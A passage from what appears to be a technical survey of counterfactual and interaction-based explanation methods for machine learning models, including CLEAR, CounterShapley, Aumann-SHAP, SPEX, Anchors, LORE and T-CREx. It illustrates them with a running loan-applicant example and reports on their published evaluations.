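### Changes that work only together

Model C approves people at $34,000 if they have an MBA. CLEAR's search on income finds the boundary at $35,000, and its search on education finds nothing, because an MBA doesn't help at $32,000. The regression could still pick up the interaction if the neighbourhood included MBA holders approved below $35,000. But if an MBA counts for as much distance as $5,000 of income, and only these two features vary, the nearest approved applicants all earn just over $35,000 and have no MBA, so the equation is the same as for Model B.

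Including some MBA holders wouldn't completely solve the problem. A plain product of income and MBA implies that the degree matters more and more as income rises. Under Model C it matters only from $34,000 up to $35,000, so the exact equation is

$$\text{score}=0.40+0.10\,[\text{income}\ge 35]+0.10\,\text{MBA}\,[34\le\text{income}<35]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A user could force the last term into the regression, but only someone who already knew about the range would think of it.

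For the bank that requires both an income of $34,000 and a debt of at most $6,000, neither of Mr Jones's searches finds a boundary, because no change to a single feature gets him approved. CLEAR may still find approved applicants among its synthetic ones and fit a reasonable equation, but it has no counterfactual to report or to check the equation against. Cases like this don't lower its published scores, because the percentages cover only boundaries that the searches found. White and d'Avila Garcez left counterfactuals with several changed features to future work.

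*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* takes up the problem with CLEAR Image, a version of the method for images. Its main application is to chest X-rays that a neural network classifies as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A second network generates a healthy-looking version of the same X-ray. CLEAR Image divides both pictures into matching segments and swaps healthy segments into the original, trying every combination of one to four segments. With 15 segments, that makes 1,940 altered images. The classifier scores them all, and a logistic regression estimates how much each segment contributes to the score.

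In one X-ray, replacing either of two segments alone left the probability of disease unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43 (the equation predicted 0.44). A search that changed one segment at a time would have missed this. Only 17% of the X-rays had a counterfactual that changed a single segment. Another 78% needed two, three or four changes, and the remaining 5% had none with four or fewer. If loan models are similar, CLEAR's one-feature searches miss many counterfactuals. Trying combinations is harder with loans, however, because a segment has only two states, original or healthy, while an income can take thousands of values.

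The logistic form matters for overdetermined decisions, in which each of several causes is enough alone. Suppose that either of two diseased segments can raise the probability from about 0 to 0.99. A linear equation would have to give each of them a weight of 0.99, and would then predict 1.98 when both are present. A logistic equation adds the weights first and converts the total *w* to a probability afterwards:

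$$\text{probability}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

In one of the published examples, *w* is −4.9 for the healthy version, which gives a probability below 0.01. Putting back one diseased segment adds 11.7 to *w* and raises the probability to 0.999. A second segment alone also raises it above 0.99, and with both it stays near 1. By this test, 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined. The same form of equation would suit the loan applicant whose income and debt are each enough to get him refused.

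The developers tested CLEAR Image on 95 X-rays on which a hospital doctor had marked the disease, and on 100 artificial images made by a known rule. They divided each image into 49 squares, took the squares in the order of importance each method gave them, and counted how many wrong squares the method chose before it had hit every marked region. CLEAR Image beat LIME and two other methods by an average of 27% on the X-rays and 31% on the artificial images. On the X-rays, this test rewards a method for agreeing with the doctor. But a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons, such as a mark left by the scanner, and a faithful explanation of it would score badly. The fidelity errors, which were low, are better evidence about the classifier.

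CLEAR Image depends on a good healthy version of each image. Without one, it can black out or blur segments as LIME does. Its developers expect it would then be about as faithful as LIME, though it would still report its errors.

### Can the recipient use the equation?

Most loan applicants can't use an equation with squares, products and logistic functions. White and d'Avila Garcez answer that different people need different amounts of detail. A data scientist can study the full equation and may notice a term that makes no sense, which is a reason to distrust the prediction. Applicants can use the bar chart and a few counterfactuals instead.

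CLEAR's reports also let the user shorten the equation. One way is to fill in the features that aren't of interest. For the diabetes prediction with the insulin-age term, this leaves

$$\text{score}=0.46+0.3\,\text{glucose}+0.18\,\text{BMI}-0.05\,\text{BMI}^2$$

from which a reader can see that a change in glucose would reverse the prediction more easily than a change in body mass index. Nothing is lost as long as only these two features change. But the patient's insulin and age have disappeared into the numbers, and the short equation doesn't mention that it holds only while they stay the same. This is the problem of unstated enabling conditions again, and a note listing the fixed values would largely solve it.

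The user can also drop terms altogether and see how much fidelity is lost, though the loss can be large. White and d'Avila Garcez report that cutting the maximum number of variables from 14 to 8 reduced the share of correct boundary estimates from 80% to 35% on the income data, and from 39% to 27% on the credit data. Even eight variables is more than most customers would want to read. Adding variables doesn't always help, since the figure for the credit data was still 39% with 20 variables.

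It is still unclear whether such an equation helps people understand decisions better. White and d'Avila Garcez listed a user trial among their next steps in 2020, and the published version of the image paper still called for a user study in 2023. The paper recommends measuring fidelity first, which is reasonable because people can fully understand an explanation that is false.

The published tests of CLEAR seem to come only from its developers. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the method and its comparison with LIME but doesn't test it. There has been much more research on LIME. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) found so many variants that they set up a website to help people choose one. Most of the variants were meant to fix problems with fidelity, stability or a particular type of data.

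## Dividing the effect of a change among features and combinations

CLEAR's equation describes a whole neighbourhood of applicants. Another way to add to a counterfactual, which takes less computation, is to have the model score only the mixtures of the original input and the counterfactual instance. If the counterfactual makes two changes, there are four mixtures: neither change, each change alone, and both. From the four scores, the bank can work out how much of the improvement came from each change and how much came only from the combination.

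### Four scores for two changes

Suppose another bank has a model trained on its past borrowers, with a cutoff of 0.50. Its counterfactual for Mr Jones is that he earns more and closes one of his credit cards. The model's scores are as follows.

| Version of Mr Jones | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As he is | 0.30 | Refused |
| With the raise only | 0.49 | Refused |
| With the card closed only | 0.10 | Refused |
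| With both changes | 0.51 | Approved |

(Perhaps borrowers who closed a card were usually in trouble, except when their income had just gone up.)

The raise adds 0.19 if he keeps the card and 0.41 if he has closed it. The difference is the interaction term:

$$(0.51-0.10)-(0.49-0.30)=0.22$$

Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend of the pair. The dividend of a single change is the effect of making only that change, which is 0.19 for the raise and −0.20 for the card. The three dividends add up to the total gain of 0.21.

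Most people want one number per change, so someone has to divide the 0.22 between the raise and the card. The Shapley value does this by averaging each change's effect over the possible orders. With two changes *a* and *b*, the value of *a* is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(s_a-s_0)+(s_{ab}-s_b)\bigr]$$

For the raise, this is the average of 0.19 and 0.41, or 0.30. For the card, it is the average of −0.20 and 0.02, or −0.09. Each average equals the change's own dividend plus half of the interaction term.

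If Mr Jones sees only these two values, he will conclude that closing the card hurts his application. He will keep the card, score 0.49 and be refused. Closing the card is necessary for approval but has a negative value because the average includes the order in which he closes the card before he gets the raise. The calculation doesn't use the cutoff, so if the bank lowered it to 0.49, he would no longer need to close the card, but the values would stay the same.

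The bank could instead apply the formulas to the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. As with SHAP, each change would then have a value of 0.5, whether Mr Jones needed both or either was enough alone. The interaction term separates these cases, since it is 1 when he needs both changes and −1 when either is enough. A bank that reports Shapley values should therefore report the interaction term too, or show him the four scores instead.

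### CounterShapley and its charts

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, introduced this use of Shapley values under the name CounterShapley. For a counterfactual with *K* changes, the value of change *i* is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{V}\frac{|V|!\,(K-|V|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl(s_{V\cup\{i\}}-s_V\bigr)$$

where *V* runs over all sets of the other changes, and *s* with a subscript is the score after those changes. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *V* come before *i*. SHAP usually measures from the model's average prediction, whereas CounterShapley measures from the applicant's own score, so its values add up to the gain that the counterfactual brings.

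The calculation needs 2<sup>*K*</sup> scores, which is 8 for three changes, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. This is usually feasible because most counterfactual searches are designed to change few features.

Meulemeester and colleagues give an example in which a refused applicant would have been approved with four differences: age 30 instead of 20, a salary of $2,200 instead of $1,500, female instead of male, and California instead of New York. One of their three charts, the "greedy" chart, shows the effect of making the most helpful change first, then the most helpful of those remaining at each step. Sex comes first with a small gain, and salary later brings the largest gain. In a bar chart of the CounterShapley values, sex accounts for 40.6% of the total gain and salary for only 23.2%, because salary has its large effect only after sex and state have changed. An applicant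 who suspects discrimination learns much more from the bar chart than from the plain counterfactual, which lists sex as one of four changes.

The "constellation" chart plots the scores of all 16 mixtures. It is the hardest of the three to read but the most informative, since it shows which combinations cross the cutoff. For one counterfactual in the data on who earns more than $50,000, it showed that one of the changes, a new occupation, was unnecessary. In data on wine quality, it showed a real case like Mr Jones's credit card, where a feature had a negative value but the other changes did not reverse the prediction unless that feature changed too. Meulemeester and colleagues call such cases rare but don't count them.

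Meulemeester and colleagues also compared CounterShapley with SHAP and LIME on models simple enough to check. One was a decision tree that used three of five features. CounterShapley and SHAP gave the two unused features values of exactly zero, while LIME always gave them nonzero values. Another was a random forest trained on three informative features and three of pure noise. Each noise feature had a nonzero CounterShapley value in 3% to 7% of explanations, compared with 31% to 84% for the informative ones. This is largely because the counterfactual search rarely changed the noise features. Meulemeester and colleagues say that these comparisons don't rank the methods, because nobody agrees on what a correct explanation is. They left tests with users to future work.

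Some mixtures describe people who could not exist. Meulemeester and colleagues point out that SHAP can produce someone who is both married and single. Mixing only two inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's age from 20 to 28 and her years of employment from 2 to 10, one of the mixtures is a 20-year-old who has worked since she was ten. The training data contains nobody like her, so the model's score for her is more or less arbitrary, yet it counts as much as any real person's score.

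A feature with the same value in both inputs also has that value in every mixture of them. Under Model D, Mr Jones owes $8,000 both before and after his raise, so CounterShapley attributes the whole gain of 0.10 to his income, and even the constellation chart shows nothing about the $10,000 debt limit.

### Using values in between

CounterShapley splits every interaction equally among the changes involved. *Aumann-SHAP* rejects this because the changes may play different roles. One feature may have to change early for the combination to have any effect, while another only adds to the effect later.

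The method divides each change into small steps, such as ten steps of $400 for a $4,000 raise. It computes the interaction term at every combination of steps. It then calculates a Shapley value for each step, treating it as a separate change, and adds up the values for each feature. With one step per feature, the result is the equal split again.

The paper's test case is a model with the term *x*₁*x*₂², where both features go from 0 to 1. The interaction is 1, and an equal split gives each feature 0.5. As the steps get finer, the new method's split approaches 1/3 for *x*₁ and 2/3 for *x*₂, because the squared feature accounts for more of the growth when both move together. The paper calls these fractions the ground truth. But they are the limit of the method's own formula, so the test shows that the computation converges but not that this is the right way to divide the credit.

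Thresholds can make the division odd. Suppose the bank that requires an income of at least $34,000 and a debt of at most $6,000 gives Mr Jones a counterfactual with an income of $36,000 and a debt of $6,000. He needs both changes, which together add 0.10 to his score, and an equal split gives 0.05 to each. But if each change is divided into ten steps and the twenty steps are taken in random order, the debt gets 99.5% of the 0.10. This is because his income almost always reaches $34,000 before his debt reaches $6,000, so the last repayment nearly always completes the combination. Mr Jones would think that his income hardly mattered. If the counterfactual had an income of $34,000 instead, the split would be equal.

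He can't learn the income threshold from these shares, either. He could locate it, at least roughly, from the grid of scores used to compute them, because with his debt at $6,000, he scores 0.40 with an income of $33,600 and 0.50 with an income of $34,000. A bank that wants to reveal thresholds should print the grid. If the counterfactual changes only one feature, there is no interaction and the method doesn't use intermediate values, so it gives income the same 0.10 under Model A, where a partial raise helps, and under Model B, where it doesn't.

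The practical gains over an equal split are modest so far. On German credit data, the two methods ranked the changes differently for 17 of 138 applicants. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers turned a 1 into a 7 by copying over pixels in order of importance. The classifier's probability for a 7 reached one half after four pixels with the new method, five with an equal split, and 14 when they started with the pixels that differed most. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using Shapley values rather than from the grid.

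In a heart disease model, the interaction term for cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading is 0.0103. An equal split gives cholesterol a share of 0.0034, while *Aumann-SHAP* gives it −0.0044. This is better described as a difference between two ways of dividing about one percentage point than as the correction of an error that could mislead doctors, which is how the paper presents it. Neither share shows what would happen to the score if a patient's cholesterol fell.

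Yes-or-no features, such as having a checking account, also pose a problem because they have no values in between. The paper proposes blending the scores at the two ends instead of giving the model an impossible input. For two such features, this always produces an equal split. But in the paper's main credit example, which it describes as having a checking account and clearing a poor credit history, the split is 0.114 to 0.018, so the models may have scored some applicants who could not exist.

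A grid with ten steps per feature needs 121 scores for two changes, 14,641 for four and about 1.8 million for six. The developers consider up to six changes manageable with moderately fine steps and suggest random sampling for more. In their experiments, between 5 and 15 steps gave stable shares. Tree ensembles needed the most steps because a finer grid can reveal another split value. The developers' proof that the shares converge as the grid gets finer covers only smooth models.

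### Scoring interactions among three or more changes

With two changes there is only one interaction term to compute. With three, researchers disagree about what the interaction between two of them even is. Suppose that a bank approves Mr Jones only after a raise, a repayment and an MBA. All three together take his score from 0.40 to 0.52, and anything less leaves it at 0.40. The dividend of all three is

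$$s_{abc}-s_{ab}-s_{ac}-s_{bc}+s_a+s_b+s_c-s_0=0.12$$

Measured by the Harsanyi dividend, the raise and the repayment don't interact, because together they have no effect without the MBA. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, prefer the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the interaction over every way of setting the other features. The interaction is 0 without the MBA and 0.12 with it, so the index is 0.06. (The figure they print for their own three-feature example is twice what their formula gives.) The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to pairs, is 0.04.

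Patel and colleagues argue from four axioms, or conditions that any good measure should meet. Relabelling the features shouldn't change the measure. The interaction among all the features should equal their dividend. If a set of features has a larger joint effect in one model than in another, regardless of the other features, its measure should be larger too. And when two features are merged into one, its influence should be the sum of theirs, so that it doesn't matter whether a program treats "isn't" as one word or as "is" and "n't". They prove that only the Banzhaf index meets all four conditions. Shapley values don't meet the last.

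If someone fits an equation with products of pairs to the scores of all the mixtures, giving every mixture equal weight, the coefficient of each product is the Banzhaf index for that pair. But Banzhaf values need not add up to the total gain, a property that many people want. In the example, the three pairs have Shapley–Taylor values of 0.04 each, which add up to the gain of 0.12, while their Banzhaf values add up to 0.18.

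The proof resolves the question only for people who accept the axioms. For Mr Jones, a dividend of 0 for the raise and the repayment is accurate as long as he has no MBA. The value of 0.06 is an average over two situations, and the interaction isn't 0.06 in either of them. With three changes, it seems simpler to show him all eight scores.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

A long text has too many mixtures to show them all. Researchers who study language models usually compare the text with versions in which a neutral token masks some of the words, and a text of 100 words has about 10<sup>30</sup> such versions. In "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns a positive review into a negative one. A method that scores single words gives "never" and "fails" positive values but does not show that they work as a pair.

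*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) finds such combinations in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, which can be words, sentences or patches of an image. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and that each involves few parts, usually no more than five. It writes the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of parts. Each term adds a fixed amount if an even number of the parts in its set are present and subtracts that amount if the number is odd. Most terms are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, so that it can work out which terms are large without testing them all. For 100 parts, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model, although there are 75 million possible sets of five parts alone.

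To measure accuracy, Kang and colleagues used the sum of large terms to predict the model's output under new random masks. On three datasets, the predictions were up to about 20% better than those of methods that score each part separately. On questions whose answers depend on several sentences from different articles, SPEX also picked out the sentences that people had marked as necessary more often than other interaction methods did. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that people had marked which text was relevant but not which parts work together, so the overlap doesn't confirm the interactions. It also notes that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

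Kang and colleagues also examined a wrong answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They changed the familiar trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever would only strain the reader's muscles. When asked whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92% of the time. According to SPEX, the combination of the two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards this answer. The model may have memorised the original puzzle, but one example can't establish this.

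Twenty thousand runs of a large model take a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number by about a factor of ten by also assuming that important combinations contain smaller important ones. They checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, where dropping one part from an important combination left something that was also on the list of important combinations more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains boosted trees to imitate it and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, with inputs of up to 512 words, its predictions were roughly 15% to 25% better than those of a method that scores parts separately.

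The extra assumption fails for rules like the fraud check, in which exactly one of two changes must happen. Neither change has any effect when averaged over whether the other has happened, so no smaller combination reveals the rule. Boosted trees can still find such a rule between two features, but Butler and colleagues report that the trees did poorly on simulated functions built from similar rules with five features each. The explanations can also be hard to read. Matching the full accuracy took about 200 terms per input, and both research groups admit that people find lists of interactions hard to interpret.

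### What no division of the score can show

Shapley values have a more fundamental limitation than the time they take to compute. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attributions that are *complete* and *linear*. An attribution is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for some baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the value it would have alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

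According to the theorem, no one can draw a certain conclusion from such a value about how the score behaves near the input. For any two ways the score might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling, there are two models, one that behaves each way, for which the feature gets the same value. Someone who uses only the value to distinguish such models therefore has no better guarantee of being right than a coin toss would give.

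The proof requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range the question is about, and the class of possible models to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. The baseline can be a single input, so the theorem seems to cover CounterShapley too, with the counterfactual as the baseline.

For example, Mr Jones's raise to $35,000 is the only change, so by completeness his income must get a value of 0.10. Before his income reaches $35,000, his score could rise steadily (as under Model A), stay flat (as under Model B), or fall at first and then climb steeply. The value is 0.10 in all three cases, so he can't tell from it whether half the raise would help, do nothing or hurt.

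Bilodeau and colleagues also tested experimentally whether the methods work in practice despite failing in the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For a sample of inputs, they used each method to judge whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. When a model is linear, all of these methods answer such questions correctly.

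Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know and then querying the model directly. They prove that this works for models whose output can't change faster than a known rate. For ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. Mr Jones could answer most questions about his income alone from the 301 scores on his curve. However, the guarantee doesn't cover models whose score can jump, such as Model B.

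## Rules that state ranges and conditions

A counterfactual instance is a single point. A bank can describe a region instead by giving a range for each feature that matters and the model's decision inside those ranges. Under Model D, the rule is that the bank approves anyone with an income of at least $35,000 and a debt of at most $10,000. From this, Mr Jones learns about the debt limit, which no minimal counterfactual could show him. He also learns that an income of $36,000 would be enough, which the letter about $35,000 left open. If the bank adds that it couldn't widen the rule without including applicants the model refuses, he knows that both limits matter.

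The bank can distinguish Model A from Model B with rules about the score, but not with rules about the decision, because both models approve people with incomes of $35,000 or more. To score at least 0.45, a person needs an income of $33,500 under Model A and $35,000 under Model B. If the rules for several scores all have the same minimum income, the score jumps at that income.

### Rules for the decision the model made

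Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, moved from LIME's linear equations to rules. An anchor is a rule that the input meets and that almost guarantees the model's present decision, whatever values the other features have. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{precision}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ meets }A\bigr),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P(z\text{ meets }A)$$

Here *A* is the rule, *x* is the input, *f* is the model's decision (not its score), and *z* is a random input. For tabular data, *z* comes from real records.

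The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, using only conditions that the input being explained meets. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by querying the model on random inputs that satisfy the rule, and it keeps the ten most precise candidates in each round. Among the rules that reach the required precision (95% in the published examples), it returns the one with the highest coverage.

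In one anchor for a model trained on Lending Club loans, a credit score of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan". In another, a credit score between 649 and 699, together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000, leads to "good loan". A very low credit score was enough on its own, but in the middle range loan size mattered too. The MBA has a similar role in Model C.

An anchor for a refusal doesn't show how to get an approval. Under Model D, Mr Jones's anchor would be an income below $35,000. The bank refuses everyone below that income, but this doesn't mean it approves everyone above it, and the anchor leaves out the debt limit.

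The income limit may not be accurate either. According to Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation for a software version of the method, the program first divides each numerical feature into bins, such as tenths of the population. If one bin runs from $30,000 to $38,000, the program can't state a limit of $35,000, because a range can only end at the edge of a bin. A range that ends at $38,000 includes some approved applicants. If this makes the required precision impossible to reach, the program returns the best rule it found. The Alan Turing Institute lists such arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations.

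Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied anchors to new cases from three datasets. These users' predictions were right 93% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model, compared with 66% to 81% for users who applied LIME's equations to every case. But the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases.

A study with 26 machine learning students had a similar result. After seeing one explanation, students shown anchors got at least 93% of their predictions right in each of the four tasks, while students shown LIME explanations got between 58% and 98% right, depending on the task. Students shown anchors answered "I don't know" far more often, which was usually the right response to a case that the anchor didn't cover.

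Anchors are least useful close to the decision cutoff. For one person with a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including country, race, sex and occupation. Applicants a bank has narrowly refused are likely to get long rules like this, though they may be the ones who most want an explanation.

### Reading both kinds of rule from a local tree

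*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) added rules that state when the model would make the other decision. Its method, LORE, builds a small decision tree that approximates the model near one input.

LORE first generates examples for the tree to learn from. One run collects inputs that get the same decision as the original, and another collects inputs that get the other decision. Each run makes copies of the original input, swaps feature values between them, and replaces some values at random. It keeps the altered copies that are close to the original and get the decision it is collecting, and repeats this ten times. The tree then learns from about 1,000 of these inputs, labelled with the model's decisions.

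The factual rule is the path the original input takes through the tree. Every path to the other decision is a possible counterfactual rule, and LORE returns the ones for which the input fails the fewest conditions.

In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 asks for a loan. The factual rule is that the model refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. The tree has four paths to approval, and in two of them the applicant fails only one condition:

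- aged 25 or under, a clerk, with an income above 900
- aged 18 to 25, with a job in the "other" category

The first rule contains an enabling condition, since an income above 900 is enough only up to the age of 25. In the same tree, a clerk who has turned 26 needs more than 1,500. An applicant who takes a few years to get his raise would want to know this, but a plain counterfactual would have left it out.

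A tree produced by LORE relates changes in the input to changes in the decision over whole ranges. If the tree is accurate, it seems to be the kind of generalisation that Woodward asks for, although White and d'Avila Garcez remark in a footnote that LORE produces trees and not equations, and find it unclear whether such a method could meet his definition.

The method's weak point is accuracy. On German credit data, the tree scored 99% for agreement with the model on the tree's own training examples, using a measure that combines two kinds of error. Yet for 7.5% of applicants, the tree got wrong the decision it was meant to explain. For data on criminal defendants, the figure was about 6%.

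The tree can also misplace a threshold. If LORE's refused examples all lie near Mr Jones's income of $32,000 and its approved ones all lie just above $35,000, a tree can split anywhere between the two groups and still fit every example. If it splits at $33,500, he will be told that $33,500 is enough. If none of the examples combines a high income with a debt above $10,000, the tree can't contain Model D's debt limit.

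### Ranges for one person and for a group

*Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) proposes giving people ranges because they can't always follow advice exactly. The method trains a random forest to imitate the model and then works in two stages.

The first stage decides which features to change. For each set of features *S*, it estimates

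$$P\bigl(\text{desired decision}\mid \text{all features outside }S\text{ have the applicant's values}\bigr)$$

and picks the smallest set for which this probability is high enough. For Mr Jones's income, this is the share of approvals among people with his debt and no MBA. It depends on the population as well as on the model. If only half of these people earn $35,000 or more, the probability is 0.5 under Model B, even though a raise to $35,000 always works.

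In the second stage, the method looks for ranges of the chosen features. It collects the forest's leaves that fit the applicant's other features and where the desired decision is likely enough, then merges neighbouring leaves into the largest box it can. Sometimes there are several separate boxes.

One of their examples is a 20-year-old man who earns 35,000 and works 25 hours a week. Under the local rule for him, he would probably get a loan if he earned 40,000 to 50,000 and worked 35 to 50 hours a week, with everything else unchanged. A regional rule covers a group, such as people aged 20 to 30 who earn between 20,000 and 45,000. The rule for this group has a salary range of 40,000 to 50,000 and a range of 35 to 45 hours a week, and its only other condition is that their age stays between 20 and 30.

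The difference matters for enabling conditions. Under Model D, a local rule would include the condition that Mr Jones keep his debt at $8,000, like the proviso that Beckers's account suggests. A regional rule could allow any debt up to $10,000.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the rules by drawing a realistic counterfactual instance from each. On three datasets (criminal defendants, breast cancer and diabetes), the instances from local rules got the desired decision 90% to 100% of the time, and those from regional rules 89% to 99%. AReS, an older method for groups, cuts features into bins in advance, and its success rate ranged from 34% to 100%. But it changed fewer features on the breast cancer data, three or four compared with seven to nine for the new rules. When Amoukou and Brunel added small random errors to the recommended values, the decision stayed the same in at least 96% of cases.

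They also used local rules to explain predicted house prices in California. For one district, the predicted price would probably rise to between $200,000 and $250,000 if the number of rooms increased from 703 to between 2,132 and 3,546, and the number of bedrooms from 202 to between 214 and 491. The number of households stays at 212, so each would have at least ten rooms on average. The rule's estimated probability is 0.97, but this describes the model and doesn't make the change practical for the district.

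### Saying which rule suits whom

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, build rules for the whole model at once and then work out which rule is best for each person. Their method, T-CREx, goes through these steps:

1. It trains a decision tree, or a small forest, to imitate the model on real data. Every branching point and leaf of the tree corresponds to a box, which is a set of feature ranges.
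2. It keeps the boxes that are *valid*. A box must contain at least a share ρ of the data (its feasibility), and the model must give the desired decision for at least a share τ of the people in it (its accuracy).
3. It discards any valid box that lies inside a larger valid box. The remaining ones are the *maximal* rules.
4. It cuts the whole input space into cells along the edges of these rules. Everyone in a cell has to change the same features to satisfy a given rule.
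5. It finds the best rule for each cell, which is the one that requires the fewest changes. If two rules tie, the one that contains more people wins.
6. It merges cells that share a best rule, using a second decision tree. The merged cells are the *metarules*, which describe the people for whom each rule is best.

To explain a decision, the program then only has to look up the metarule that the person falls under.

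T-CREx lists the conditions a person fails under "change to" and those the person already meets under "while keeping", so the wording of the explanation depends on the person. This separates the required change from the conditions that enable it. The table shows how the exact rules for Models C and D would look in this format.

| Model | Applicant | Change to | While keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Mr Jones, first rule | Income of at least $35,000 | |
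| C | Mr Jones, second rule | Income of at least $34,000 and an MBA | |
| C | Someone with an MBA who earns $32,000 | Income of at least $34,000 | The MBA |
| D | Mr Jones | Income of at least $35,000 | Debt of at most $10,000 |
| D | His neighbour, who earns $32,000 and owes $12,000 | Income of at least $35,000 and debt of at most $10,000 | |

Both rows for Model D contain the same rule, and Mr Jones can see from his that he has $2,000 of debt to spare.

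However, T-CREx might not find these rules. Two boxes from the same tree are either separate or nested, but the two rules for Model C overlap, because someone with an MBA and an income of $40,000 satisfies both. A single tree can therefore produce only one of them in full. A forest could produce both, but the metarules might leave out the MBA. T-CREx considers only how many features change, not by how much. Someone with an MBA who earns $32,000 has to change one feature under either rule, so the tie goes to the rule that contains more people. If that is the first rule, she will hear that she needs $35,000, when $34,000 would be enough.

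T-CREx can also drop an enabling condition. Suppose that 435 of 1,000 applicants earn at least $35,000, and 35 of these owe more than $10,000. Under Model D, the bank approves the other 400. The rule "income of at least $35,000" then has an accuracy of 92%. If τ is 0.9, this rule is valid, and because its box is larger than that of the correct rule, which also limits debt to $10,000, T-CREx discards the correct rule. If τ is 0.99, the rule must include the debt limit.

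### How T-CREx performed

Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan compared T-CREx with AReS, LORE and RF-OCSE, a method designed for random forests. They tested the methods on boosted trees, using nine public datasets with 768 to 30,718 records, including data on credit card defaults, home equity loans, income and diabetes. They set ρ to 2% and ran T-CREx with a single tree, once with τ at 0.9 and once at 0.99.

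The stricter version produced the most accurate rules on eight of the nine datasets. The looser version produced the rules that covered the most people on all nine, and the shortest rules on seven. Most methods required people to change only one or two features. RF-OCSE's rules were often so narrow that nobody in the test data satisfied them.

T-CREx was also much faster. It processed all the test cases in all nine datasets in less than five seconds, while AReS took about a minute per case on the home equity data. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because RF-OCSE had to explain a forest that imitated the model, and the comparison used only LORE's simplest rule for each case. But these adjustments probably don't explain speed differences of up to several thousandfold.

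On the income data, the looser version summarised the model's "high income" predictions with two rules and five metarules. The rule for an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week required being married and having at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. A 55-year-old who was otherwise the same would also have to work at least 41 hours. A single counterfactual for either person would have missed this interaction with age.

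Some of the advice is useless for recourse. In the diabetes data, one rule requires an age of 30 or less, so some people would have to be a few years younger. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that T-CREx can't yet exclude such changes.

The number of cells can also grow exponentially with the number of features. In the worst case, four rules and ten features could produce 9<sup>10</sup> cells, about 3.5 billion. The number is usually much smaller because rules often share limits, but with larger forests some runs exceeded the 100,000 cells the researchers allowed. In other runs, on three of the nine datasets, no box was valid.

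### What happens outside the rule

One condition in the 45-year-old's rule is working no more than 40 hours. It would be odd if working 41 hours lowered the model's prediction, and the rule doesn't imply that it would. A rule of this type is only *sufficient*, meaning that the model usually gives the desired decision inside the ranges and may or may not give it outside them. Someone who reads "while keeping" as a warning could turn down extra hours unnecessarily.

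Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for regions that are also *necessary*, so that the model doesn't give the decision outside them. Their measure adapts the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which Judea Pearl defined for causes that are either present or absent. It is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. For an input region *A* and a set of outputs *B*, they estimate it as

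$$\text{PNS}(A,B)=P\bigl(f(x)\in B\mid x\in A\bigr)\times P\bigl(f(x)\notin B\mid x\notin A\bigr)$$

The program draws one sample of inputs from inside the region and another from outside it. It queries the model on both samples, computes the share of each that behaves as it should, and multiplies the two shares.

The table applies this to the 1,000 applicants under Model D. Suppose 100 of the 400 people the bank approves earn at least $50,000.

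| Rule for approval | Approved inside | Refused outside | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000, debt of at most $10,000 | 100 of 100 | 600 of 900 | 0.67 |
| Income of at least $35,000 | 400 of 435 | 565 of 565 | 0.92 |
| Income of at least $35,000, debt of at most $10,000 | 400 of 400 | 600 of 600 | 1.00 |

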